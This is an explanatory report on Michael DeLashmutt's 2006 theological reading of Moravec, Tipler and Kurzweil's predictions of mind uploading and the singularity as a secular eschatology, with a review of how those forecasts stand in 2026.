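# Michael DeLashmutt's reading of Kurzweil and Moravec as religious eschatology

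## The article and its terms

Michael DeLashmutt's *A Better Life Through Information Technology?* (2006) is an article of Christian theology about the predictions of three scientists and engineers: Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Frank Tipler, a mathematics professor at Tulane University who writes on cosmology; and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur. All three expect computers to carry human minds one day and so free people from bodily death. DeLashmutt argues that this expectation is an eschatology, a doctrine of last things (death, judgment, and the final destiny of persons and of the universe). On his reading, the three men look to information technology to bring about that destiny, as Christians look to God.

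The article appeared in June 2006 in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science (volume 41, pages 267 to 288). DeLashmutt was then a teaching fellow in practical theology at the University of Aberdeen and was finishing a doctorate at Glasgow. According to General Seminary's *The Rev. Michael W. DeLashmutt, PhD*, he later held senior posts at Sarum College, Luther Seminary and Trinity Lutheran College, joined the General Theological Seminary in New York in 2016, and became an Episcopal priest in 2020. He is now the seminary's dean of the chapel and associate professor of theology. Day1's *The Rev. Dr. Michael W. DeLashmutt*, a 2026 profile, describes artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the main concerns of his work.

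### Three texts of 2006

DeLashmutt first presented the argument in a talk at the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion in Philadelphia on 19 November 2005. He developed the talk into the *Zygon* article and a shorter paper, *Immanence for Transcendence*, in the journal *GOLEM*. The two share whole sentences, but the *Zygon* article has fuller definitions and closer readings of Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil. In the *GOLEM* paper he spends more time on where such hopes come from. Modern Europe, he writes, had already produced secular eschatologies in its faith in progress, socialist revolution and empire, each of which promised a utopia that people could reach by their own efforts. Those faiths have mostly collapsed, but the awareness of death behind them remains, and he thinks it now sustains the hope of technological immortality. In the same paper he also argues that bad theology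 does practical harm, and asks what a Christian version of the posthuman would look like.

Both papers draw on DeLashmutt's doctoral thesis, *Sketches Towards a Theology of Technology*, which he submitted in April 2006. Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil appear only in its eighth and last chapter. The earlier chapters cover the philosophy of technology, the history of computing, and a good deal of science fiction, in support of a much larger claim that the culture around information technology since the mid-1980s functions as a "quasi-religion". He also explains his theological method in the thesis, whereas he mostly takes it for granted in the *Zygon* article.

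### The theological vocabulary

Something is transcendent if it lies beyond the finite world, and immanent if it lies wholly within it. Christian theology, as DeLashmutt presents it in the thesis, has to hold on to both ideas, because it teaches that God is present in the world and yet not contained by it. So he has no quarrel with people who find meaning in material things. His complaint is against a theology that is *purely* immanent, one whose highest hope is a thing that finite beings could build. (The word needs some care in the *Zygon* article. When DeLashmutt contrasts Tipler's remote end of the cosmos with Kurzweil's "far more immanent goal", the contrast is one of time, and "imminent" would make better sense.)

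DeLashmutt can treat the forecasts of engineers as theology because he borrows a definition of religion from Paul Tillich, a twentieth-century German-American Protestant theologian. Tillich described religion as the state of "being grasped by something unconditional, holy, absolute", and called whatever does the grasping a person's ultimate concern. An ultimate concern demands total surrender and promises total fulfilment. Tillich did not confine it to feeling, because it takes hold of the whole person, including reason. DeLashmutt reads Tillich as saying that a search for the ultimate runs through all human culture, and that the established religions are particular forms of it. On that definition, a roboticist with no creed can still have a religion if everything he hopes for depends on robots.

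This definition is wide enough to cover many settings where nobody professes a religion, and calling something religious in this sense does not condemn it. DeLashmutt therefore needs a test to separate good theology from bad, which he also takes from his reading of Tillich. A theological model is authentic if it points beyond itself to something infinite and unconditioned. A hope placed ultimately in a machine fails this test because the machine is as finite as the person it was meant to save. DeLashmutt is open about his standpoint, calling the project "unabashedly theological" and measuring technology against the kerygma, the Christian proclamation of the gospel. A reader who does not share that norm could accept his description of these hopes as religious and still reject his verdict on them.

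DeLashmutt organises his argument around two terms, "techno-theology" and "theology of technology". A techno-theology rests religious hopes, such as a better life or victory over death, on technology. Someone who expects to live forever because computers keep improving holds a techno-theology. It can be implicit, so Moravec and Kurzweil may each hold one even though they profess no theology. A theology of technology starts from an existing religious tradition and uses it to interpret and judge particular technologies, for example by asking whether a device helps a congregation care for its neighbours. DeLashmutt wants more people to do this, and he calls the quality they look for in a technology "appropriateness".

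### Technology, speculative science and the posthuman

DeLashmutt defines technologies as tools that extend human agency and will but differ in kind from the humans who use them. He argues that they have no fixed essence, because an essence would have to stay the same and actual devices keep changing. A device's meaning depends on why someone invented it and how people use it. The device itself is neither good nor evil, and its designers and users are responsible for it. He sets this view against Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Albert Borgmann, who in his opinion treat technology as having a single dominating character. In the thesis he makes the same charge of "technological essentialism" against optimists who believe that technology as such will keep improving until it meets every human need.

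Moravec and Kurzweil predict that some machines will stop being tools and become persons, and that some persons will come to live in machines. If a technology is by definition distinct from a human being, the definition rules out both predictions without any argument about minds.

It also leaves DeLashmutt with a puzzle, which he raises himself, about how a technology could come to carry anybody's ultimate concern. He follows the theologian F. W. Dillistone in distinguishing signs, which point unambiguously to one thing, from symbols, which need interpreting and can point past the visible world. Religion relies on symbols, but technologies are like signs because they have plain functions. DeLashmutt answers by separating a technology's *effect*, what it does to the object it works on, from its *affect*, what it does to the person looking at it. In an example he borrows from Tillich, awe before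 a great ship or an aeroplane is entirely proper, but it goes wrong when the person feeling it focuses on the object and forgets the people who made and sail it. He thinks writers about the technological future make this mistake on a very large scale.

DeLashmutt calls Kurzweil and Moravec's kind of writing speculative science, by which he means scientific reflection mainly about what science will discover or build in the future. (The phrase once meant theoretical knowledge in general, and Thomas Aquinas counted theology as a speculative science in that older sense.) DeLashmutt distinguishes it from science fiction. A novelist invents a future and looks back from it, making the present appear strange and open to criticism, whereas a speculative scientist extends present trends forward and offers the result as an informed guess. The distinction is not strict, since, as DeLashmutt notes in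 the *GOLEM* paper, both Kurzweil and Moravec have acknowledged science fiction's influence on them.

DeLashmutt also contrasts speculative science with the thought experiment. Erwin Schrödinger used a hypothetical cat, which quantum theory seems to make both alive and dead until somebody looks, to illustrate a problem in physics. DeLashmutt says a speculative scientist could reply that physics is incomplete and that alive-dead cats may yet be found. He names no scientist who argues this, and the example is close to caricature, but it shows that he objects to the habit of treating every present obstacle as something the future will remove.

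Posthumanism has two senses in these texts. In the futurist sense, it is the belief that humans will use technology to become, or to build, the next stage of evolution. In philosophy and cultural theory, posthumanists attack humanism, the view that the autonomous, reasoning individual is the centre of his or her world. Writers such as Bruno Latour and Donna Haraway hold instead that people have always been hybrids of biology, culture and tools. DeLashmutt treats both senses as expressions of a single striving to get beyond the human. This seems hasty, because on his own account the theorists tend to dissolve the individual into a network, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec want the individual to survive, indefinitely if possible. The article is about the futurists, so this report uses "posthuman" to mean a being that succeeds present humans through technology, whether it descends from them or they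 made it.

### Wiener, Lanier and cybernetic totalism

DeLashmutt does not think that work on computers had to lead to such hopes, and he cites Norbert Wiener as evidence. Wiener was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he argued that his field "impinged" on religion at three points, which DeLashmutt gives as machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and machines that enter into social, cultural and biological life. As DeLashmutt reconstructs it, the argument relies on the doctrine that God made humans in the divine image, which protected God's standing as the only true creator. If machines can learn and reproduce, humans are no longer unique in what they do, and if machines also merge with human life, humans are no longer unique in what they are. God also stops being the only maker of such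 creatures if humans can make them.

DeLashmutt finds this argument "somewhat crass" but values the book because it shows that theology and human culture, including machines, share common ground as sources of self-knowledge. He restates Wiener's worry about people as the question "When technology becomes human, what do humans become?" Wiener wanted cyberneticists to work with humility and put human beings first. He never proposed that computers should replace God or be worshipped.

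DeLashmutt contrasts AI research with cybernetics. Cybernetics, he says, describes how feedback systems work and includes the observer in what is under study, whereas AI is prescriptive, and its researchers take computation as the basis of thought and try to remove the observer. His main source is a 1967 book by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and a note adds Minsky's later *The Society of Mind* and works by Tom Stonier and Daniel Dennett. That is thin support for a judgment on a whole discipline, and he is actually describing an outlook that some of its leading figures shared.

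For that outlook he uses the phrase cybernetic totalism, which comes from "One-Half of a Manifesto", an essay that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published in *Wired* in 2000. As DeLashmutt summarises it, Lanier's totalist holds six beliefs:

- Patterns of information offer the clearest way to grasp reality.
- People are in essence such patterns.
- Subjective experience is an illusion.
- Darwinian evolution, understood as progress, explains all development in the cosmos.
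- Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power grows exponentially, applies at least in spirit to every kind of technology.
- Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and cosmic history will reach its completion.

DeLashmutt uses the term more loosely. He generally means the conviction that a thing becomes more real, or better understood, once a computer represents it. The six beliefs therefore can't all be attributed to everyone he calls a totalist. The third fits Kurzweil badly, since DeLashmutt reports that Kurzweil expects machines to become truly self-aware. The second fits all three writers well, because they hold some form of pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process of the mind and not the matter that carries it. Without that view, there would be little point in mind uploading, the moving or copying of a mind from the brain into a computer.

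### A change of mind

Early in the *Zygon* article, DeLashmutt says he had assumed that the main fault of these writers was this reduction of persons to patterns. He later decided that the more pressing issue for a theologian was the role they give to technology as the carrier of ultimate concern. He still often makes the older charge. But even if a philosopher answered it by proving that a mind can survive in silicon, DeLashmutt could still say that people who survived this way had put their faith in the wrong thing.

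DeLashmutt's recent work on AI seems to reverse the order. His essay *Theology After Intelligence*, a version of which he gave as a talk in September 2025, attacks "thin anthropologies", accounts of humanity that reduce it to intelligence, autonomy or productivity. He worries much more that people will forget what a human being is than that machines will become human. In a sermon for Pentecost, *This is Not an A.I. Sermon* (2026), he compares AI to the tower of Babel, and says the fault in the biblical story lay in the builders' idea of what it means to be human rather than in the tower. His subject has also changed, from uploaded minds to chatbots in parishes and classrooms, and he mentions neither Moravec nor Kurzweil in either text.

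DeLashmutt still holds, as he did in 2006, that technologies get their meaning from use. In *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (2026), written from a conference of Anglican universities, he urges Christians to resist "both technophilia and technophobia". He reports on a survey of 30 leaders of such institutions, 24 of which already use AI in teaching, and warns that refusing it may be a luxury of rich universities. In 2006 he wrote that technology itself may be neutral, but in the 2025 essay he says that tools carry the biases and inequities of their makers, and that "none of this is neutral".

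### What DeLashmutt had read

DeLashmutt draws on three of Kurzweil's books, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (in an edition he dates to 1992), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *Fantastic Voyage* (2004, with Terry Grossman). He also uses two texts from 2001, the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" and remarks from a panel at Washington National Cathedral. He does not cite *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out in 2005, the year of his Philadelphia talk. This is a real gap, because that book sets out at length Kurzweil's idea of the singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. DeLashmutt knew the idea from the 2001 essay but discusses it only briefly. He discusses no other writer on the singularity, not even Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay did much to popularize the word.

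The work DeLashmutt quotes from Moravec is older still. Apart from a 1995 magazine interview, all his quotations from Moravec come from *Mind Children* (1988). He names *Robot* (1999) as one of Moravec's two principal speculative works but never quotes it.

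## What Moravec and Kurzweil predict

Moravec and Kurzweil predict similar futures from different starting points. Moravec, a roboticist, begins with the poor fit between human minds and the world humans have made, while Kurzweil begins with graphs of how quickly technology improves.

### Moravec's mind children

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argues that human instincts evolved over about 100,000 years of hunting and gathering. Farming made life richer and more stable, but it took more labour, of a kind that did not suit those instincts. He traces slavery, domestic animals and the industrial revolution to people's efforts to escape this work. Stone-age brains also could not hold all the knowledge a complex society needs, so people divided up labour, wrote things down, and lately built machines that do some of the thinking without them. Moravec expects intelligent machines to complete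 the trend.

In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec said that people have "a Stone Age brain" but live among millions of strangers and do jobs they have to learn the way circus animals learn tricks. He said most of them would starve if technology went backwards. His remedy was to speed up evolution by changing ourselves and building "robot children" suited to the new conditions.

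Moravec calls intelligent robots children because they would learn human skills and values. He argues that humans have two kinds of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and machines. The cultural kind already carries far more information and changes much faster, and fully intelligent robots would let it continue without human bodies. From about 2050 such machines could do every essential job and spread into space. Humans would keep the Earth as a nature preserve, supported by the machines.

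Moravec bases his dates on a calculation about the retina. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) notes that the retina sends the brain about a million signals, each updated ten times a second. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise between these ratios, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Desktop computers of the time were a million times too weak, but the cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected them to catch up in forty years, around 2029.

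Moravec knew that intelligent machines would need software as well as hardware. He thought the software would come fastest from robotics, if engineers gave machines abilities in roughly the order animals evolved them. On his 1991 timetable, robots would have the brainpower of a reptile by 2010, learn like a small mammal by 2020, rehearse actions in imagination like a monkey by 2030, and reason like a person by 2040.

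### Taking the mind out of the brain

Moravec did not want to spend a long life in this future "staring stupidly" at machines while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help much, because neurons would still be slow and protein fragile. A brain transplanted into a robot body would keep its limited intelligence. So he looked for a way to move the mind out of the brain.

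In the procedure Moravec describes in *After Life*, the patient is awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer, runs it on a nearby computer, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and repeats the process one layer deeper. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new one.

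Much of the story's persuasiveness comes from the patient staying conscious and consenting at every layer, so a reader cannot easily point to a moment when the person died. But Moravec does not think survival depends on the process being gradual. His earlier version in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) also includes an instant scan that builds the new person in one go, and a wearable computer that studies its owner for years and takes over the owner's life at death. He accepts all of these as survival, so he needs an argument about what a person is.

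### Pattern identity

Moravec defends pattern identity, the view that only the pattern and process matter to a person's survival and "the rest is mere jelly". He rejects body identity, the view that a person survives only if the stuff of the body continues.

Moravec tests the two views with a matter transmitter, a device that scans a traveller, takes the body apart, and sends instructions for building a duplicate from other atoms elsewhere. On the body view the machine kills the traveller, while on the pattern view the traveller survives and arrives at the destination. If two receivers pick up the signal, two travellers step out. Moravec says both are the original, though most people feel that at least one must be a copy. He compares a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books it appears in and survives until the last copy is gone.

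He adds that a person is a process as well as a pattern, so two running copies begin to diverge at once. Destroying one immediately would lose almost nothing, but after a year apart they would be two people, and destroying either would be murder. A backup tape therefore preserves most of a person, but not whatever happened since the recording.

Kurzweil gives the best support for this view in his 2001 essay. He argues that the atoms in a body are replaced so quickly that nobody consists of the same particles as a month ago, and that a person is more like the shape water makes as it flows around rocks. This counts against identifying people with particular atoms. It counts less strongly against the view that a person is their body, because someone who holds that view can say that a body survives the gradual replacement of its parts but not being taken apart and rebuilt.

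Kurzweil then challenges his own argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he imagines that somebody scans him in his sleep, builds a new Ray, and tells the old one that his brain is no longer needed. He says he would conclude that the new Ray is somebody else, "because I'm still here". Replacing him gradually seems safer, but the result is the same as copying him and then destroying the original. Ordinary metabolism also looks like gradual replacement, and Kurzweil leaves the puzzle unsolved.

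His sleeper shows the weak point in Moravec's comparison. A sentence loses nothing when one printed copy burns, because no copy has a point of view, but whether a person is like a sentence in this respect is what is in dispute. Pattern identity also only tells us what would count as a successful transfer. It doesn't show that anyone could carry one out, although *Pattern Identity*, a critique in the Anarchist Library, treats it as the main support for believing that uploading is possible.

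Moravec also promises less personal survival than his operating-room story suggests. Uploaded minds could merge memories, and each would have strong reasons to swap its own skills for better ones, until people remembered mostly other people's lives. "An immortal cannot hope to survive unchanged," he writes in the 1986 essay. Death would remain but matter less, because the memory pool could reassemble a person who had dissolved into it. He concludes that in the very long run it makes no difference whether humans upload themselves or leave everything to the robots. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of quotations, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after enough enhancement "the person who remains may not even be you". Moravec largely accepts this description but welcomes the change.

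### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's central claim is that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Progress in any single method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method nears its physical limits. But as one method levels off, engineers find another, and technology as a whole keeps improving. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He thought computing would keep improving, because he counted chips as only the fifth method in a series that began with electromechanical calculators and passed through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

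Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, plotted by the speed that $1,000 would buy. The scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would give a straight line, but he found that the line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

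He explains the curve with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If *V* is proportional to *W*, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *V*, both grow exponentially. Now let *N*, the money spent on computing, grow exponentially too, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *N* × *V*. The rate of growth then rises exponentially as well, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (His printed solution contains a slip. It puts the square of time in the exponent, which grows more slowly than a double exponential, but his equations do imply the faster curve.)

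Kurzweil also makes a broader claim about technology as a whole, which he thinks doubles its rate of progress about every ten years. Take the rate in 2000 as one "year of progress" per calendar year. By 2010 the rate is two, by 2020 it is four, and by 2100 it is 1,024. Adding up the progress along the way gives

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years of progress in one century.

Kurzweil predicts about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century because he assumes the doubling time itself shrinks. A smooth drop from ten years to about nine over the century is enough to reach that total.

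The arithmetic is sound, but one of the two claims has better evidence than the other. Calculations per dollar can be measured, but a year of progress can't, so Kurzweil relies on the shrinking gaps between milestones he chose, from the first cells to the wheel and the World Wide Web. Someone could accept his whole graph of computers and still doubt that medicine or brain science moves at the same pace.

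### From implants to a thinking universe

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines before many of them upload their minds to one. His talk *The Singularity*, from about 2001 for the website Edge, begins with the implants that doctors already used for deafness and Parkinson's disease. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would come next and reach the brain through its capillaries without surgery. They could replace the signals from the senses with a virtual world. More importantly, they would add artificial connections to the brain's hundred trillion natural ones, eventually a million times as many. Biological intelligence stays roughly fixed while the artificial part keeps growing, so most of a person's thinking would eventually happen outside the neurons.

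The same nanobots would make a complete brain scan possible. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes two uses for it. Engineers could study the scan to learn how brains work in general, which he expected to be the more common use. They could also recreate one person's brain, memories included, on a computer, which he calls downloading and most people now call uploading. He insists that the copy would need a body, real or virtual, because so much human thought is about bodies.

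The singularity follows when enhanced minds start to improve themselves. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times cleverer and faster than today's, whose first project is to become cleverer still. People who refuse enhancement would see the machines as "transcendent servants" that meet people's every need using only a tiny part of their own attention. Intelligence would keep growing until it saturated the universe. Moravec likewise imagines a bubble of mind spreading out from the sun and turning lifeless matter into thought. The religion scholar Robert Geraci shows in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that both men kept this ending in their later books, Moravec in *Robot* and Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he writes of "dumb" matter becoming "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

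### Machine intelligence by late 2026

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to check. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second, by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from late 2022, does about 83 trillion calculations a second at standard precision, which is about 400 times less per dollar than he predicted. But he was counting simpler neural-network operations, and in the card's fastest low-precision modes the gap is only about 25 to 50 times, or about five years at one doubling a year. Moravec's forecast required much less computing power and was more accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's power in the 2020s. Soon afterwards he put that power at 100 trillion instructions a second, which the same card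 nearly reaches.

Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, says he chose that date in 1999. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by it in September 2026. Moravec's dates are later and less consistent. In the *Wired* interview, he said robots would be better than people at every job by 2040, but in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted they would only be starting to rival human intelligence by 2050.

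With three years left, Kurzweil's 2029 deadline looks plausible for work done on a computer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of two.

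These are tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on METR's tests of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Everyday work is messier too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses in-house data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of real tasks that models can handle at an 80% success rate by more than thirty times. Because horizons double every few months, a gap of that size would mean a delay of a year and a half if models improved at the same pace on real work, but Naam argues that they are improving more slowly.

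Moravec saw correctly in the 1980s that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, which surprised many people. He expected companies to sell "superb intellectual capabilities" by 2030, and they already do. But the robot he expected to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals by 2010 did not arrive on time. Machine intelligence came from neural networks, which he had listed among the fads of the 1980s, rather than from robotics. Kurzweil came closer in 2001, when he expected engineers to train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature, which fairly describes how companies build today's chatbots.

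### Uploading by late 2026

Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the brain mapping that would have to come first is far from complete. In 2001 Kurzweil expected maps of every neuron and synapse in the human brain during the 2020s. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Both teams cut dead tissue into very thin slices and imaged them one by one, much as Kurzweil had proposed for a frozen human brain. By his count of 100 billion, a human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

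A wiring diagram is also not enough to run a mind. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's diagram to simulate its brain with highly simplified neurons, and correctly predicted which cells respond to taste and set off feeding. This is a step towards emulation, but it reproduces circuits that flies have in common. An upload would have to capture what one individual has learned, including the strength of each connection. Moravec's surgeon would have to match the signals of living human tissue, layer by layer, while the patient is awake.

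The implants are further along, but still far from Kurzweil's nanobots. Neuralink has put chips into the brains of roughly a dozen people, and paralysed patients use them to control computers. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them from a cap with magnetic coils. The particles would stimulate neurons or read their activity on command from outside, whereas Kurzweil expected nanobots that were themselves computers by about 2030. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that any product is years away.

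Kurzweil still predicts that humans will merge with machines. According to expanding.mind's online outline of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects nanobots to connect the brain's outer layer to the cloud and the singularity to arrive around 2045. In 2001 he also placed the singularity just before the middle of the century.

His forecast for lifespan has moved much more. Kurzweil's predictions have always depended on medicine keeping people alive until the later technologies arrive. In the Edge talk, he expected that within ten years science would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that anyone who lived until then might live indefinitely. That date passed around 2011 without any such change. In *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, Gefen (2026) reports that Kurzweil now says 2032 and that scientists are intrigued but "far from convinced".

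## Why DeLashmutt calls these predictions an eschatology

DeLashmutt spends little time on whether these predictions will come true. He says a critic could perhaps show that Moravec's plans are unworkable, but he finds it more pressing to ask why an engineer would interpret the future of computers in such religious terms.

### How a tool becomes an object of hope

DeLashmutt starts from the difference between a technology's effect on things and its affect, the awe that people feel before something like Tillich's great ship. The trouble starts when people confuse the two. Someone impressed by what computers can do begins to see them as pointing to something larger, such as a life without limits, and the computer changes from a plain sign into a symbol. DeLashmutt compares this to the Gospel of Mark, where only people who know how to interpret the signs of God's kingdom understand them. People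 then build myths in which the machine gives them what they had hoped to receive from God. He calls the fault behind this a technological kind of concupiscence, the theological term for disordered desire.

This explains a crowd at a rocket launch better than it explains Moravec or Kurzweil. Tillich's onlooker forgets the people who built the machine, but these two men build machines for a living and are proud of it. Kurzweil writes that every point on his growth curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". In his thesis, DeLashmutt says that posthuman eschatology gives control of the future to "technology itself", but in the *Zygon* article he changes this to "human technologies". The second phrase fits the two men better, and it makes their hope look more like faith in humanity than worship of a device. DeLashmutt's objection would still apply, since humanity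 is also finite.

### Moravec's kingdom

DeLashmutt finds the Christian themes of the kingdom of God and the resurrection of the dead in Moravec's work. Christians commonly believe that the kingdom has already begun in part and will be complete at the end of history. Moravec's future has also begun in part, though it differs from the kingdom of God in who brings it about. People have lived partly through their tools since the Stone Age, which is why Moravec calls them "uncomfortable half-breeds", and a robot on Mars already extends human will to a place where no human body could survive. DeLashmutt concludes that today's robots differ from Moravec's "postbiological" future only in degree. Moravec says that the word "supernatural" would suit that future.

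The parallel with the resurrection is weaker. The patient in Moravec's operating room stays awake until the last step, and Moravec titles this part of *After Life* "Transmigration", the traditional word for a soul's passage from one body to another. That idea is more Hindu and Platonic than Christian. His backup tape is closer to resurrection, because after a fatal accident somebody reads it into a blank computer and the dead person lives again.

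DeLashmutt also gives personal survival too much weight. He says that humanity, as Moravec describes it, has an "unquenchable desire for longevity", but in the passage he quotes from *Mind Children*, cultural change has swept the human race away and its own machines have usurped it. Moravec would like to join the machines, but he is content for them to carry on alone. Moravec's eschatology is mostly about the destiny of mind in the universe, and individuals matter less to him than they do to Kurzweil.

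### Tipler at the Omega Point

Tipler is the most openly theological of the three. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he calls theology a branch of physics and says physicists can calculate how likely the dead are to rise. In DeLashmutt's account, Tipler defines a living thing as anything that codes information preserved by natural selection, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test by conversing as a human would. Such a program can last as long as there is hardware to run it. Tipler concludes that humanity must launch probes carrying minds before the sun dies, and that the probes must turn the material of the universe into one enormous computer.

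An obstacle remains, because Tipler expects the universe to collapse to a single point, the Omega Point. He gets round it by separating cosmic time from the time a mind experiences. Cosmic time runs out, but experienced time depends only on the workings of the information processor, so a mind built into the fabric of the collapsing universe could have apparently endless experiences before the end. Humanity would by then be everywhere, know everything and have as much power as the Omega Point allows. In Tipler's view it would have become God. (In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes the collapse look unlikely. DeLashmutt's criticism does not depend on the physics.)

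Tipler took the term "Omega Point" from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who used it for the fulfilment of cosmic history in Christ. DeLashmutt says Tipler drops this spiritual meaning and keeps the Omega Point only as a boundary of space and time. That seems too dismissive, since by DeLashmutt's own account humanity becomes God there.

Tipler also claimed support from Wolfhart Pannenberg, a German Lutheran theologian. As Tipler reads him, Pannenberg believed that a person's identity is coded in God as well as in the physical world. Tipler equated this with his own claim that information about each person will be reconstructed at the Omega Point. Pannenberg replied in 1997 that Christians do not need the "difficult path" through computer-based life, because communion with the risen Christ is enough basis for their hope. He added that life in the universe might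 still develop as Tipler describes. DeLashmutt calls this a "veiled endorsement", though Pannenberg says only that the two ideas are compatible.

Sjoerd Bonting, a biochemist and Anglican priest, thought Pannenberg had conceded too much. He argued that science deals with this world and theology with what transcends it, so a physicist has no language for talking about God. Pannenberg answered that theologians would then have no language for talking about the world, although Christians hope for the salvation of the whole cosmos. DeLashmutt sides with Pannenberg against Bonting, though he disagrees with Pannenberg about Tipler. His own project of reading engineers as theologians requires that science and theology can share a subject; otherwise there would be no theology in Moravec or Kurzweil for him to criticise.

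DeLashmutt objects to Tipler's claims, not to a physicist making them. In the *GOLEM* paper, he argues that Tipler tries to reach eternity by finite means and so offers only "continued finitude". In the thesis, he adds that Tipler relies on inference where Christians rely on hope. Tipler can calculate the resurrection he predicts, and people could bring it about and control it, whereas Christians wait for God to act.

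### Kurzweil's singularity

Kurzweil places his climax much sooner than Tipler does. He predicts that machines will acquire minds, human minds will move into machines, and intelligence will spread through the cosmos at the speed of light. DeLashmutt reads the singularity as the moment of salvation in this story, one that people achieve for themselves. He says Kurzweil "circumvents the need for the divine" by giving individuals the power to shape the future. Manichaeism, an ancient religion, taught that spirit is trapped in evil matter, and DeLashmutt calls Kurzweil's vision Manichean because he thinks Kurzweil wants to free pure mind from the body.

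In the thesis, DeLashmutt goes further and says that technology plays the role of the messiah. The Christian messiah overturned people's expectations and brought in the kingdom through suffering and death. DeLashmutt complains that the messiah in all three writers' work lacks this darker side, and he wonders whether it might also bring "destruction, exclusion and death".

### The three errors

DeLashmutt ends by attributing three theological errors to the futurists. They are certain that information technology will be able to do what they hope, they accept the myth of technological progress uncritically, and they treat technology as a worthy object of ultimate concern. The third is an error only for readers who accept Tillich's test, but anyone can check the other two against the futurists' texts.

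The charge of certainty fits Kurzweil well. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny tubules inside neurons perform quantum computing, which would make a brain much harder to copy. Kurzweil replied that if the tubules made neurons a thousand times more complex, this would delay his forecast by about nine years. A factor of a million would delay it by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by about 24. Hardly any discovery about the brain could count against him, because he assumes exponential growth will overcome any obstacle after a short delay. He similarly says that if there is a way around the speed of light, future intelligence will find it.

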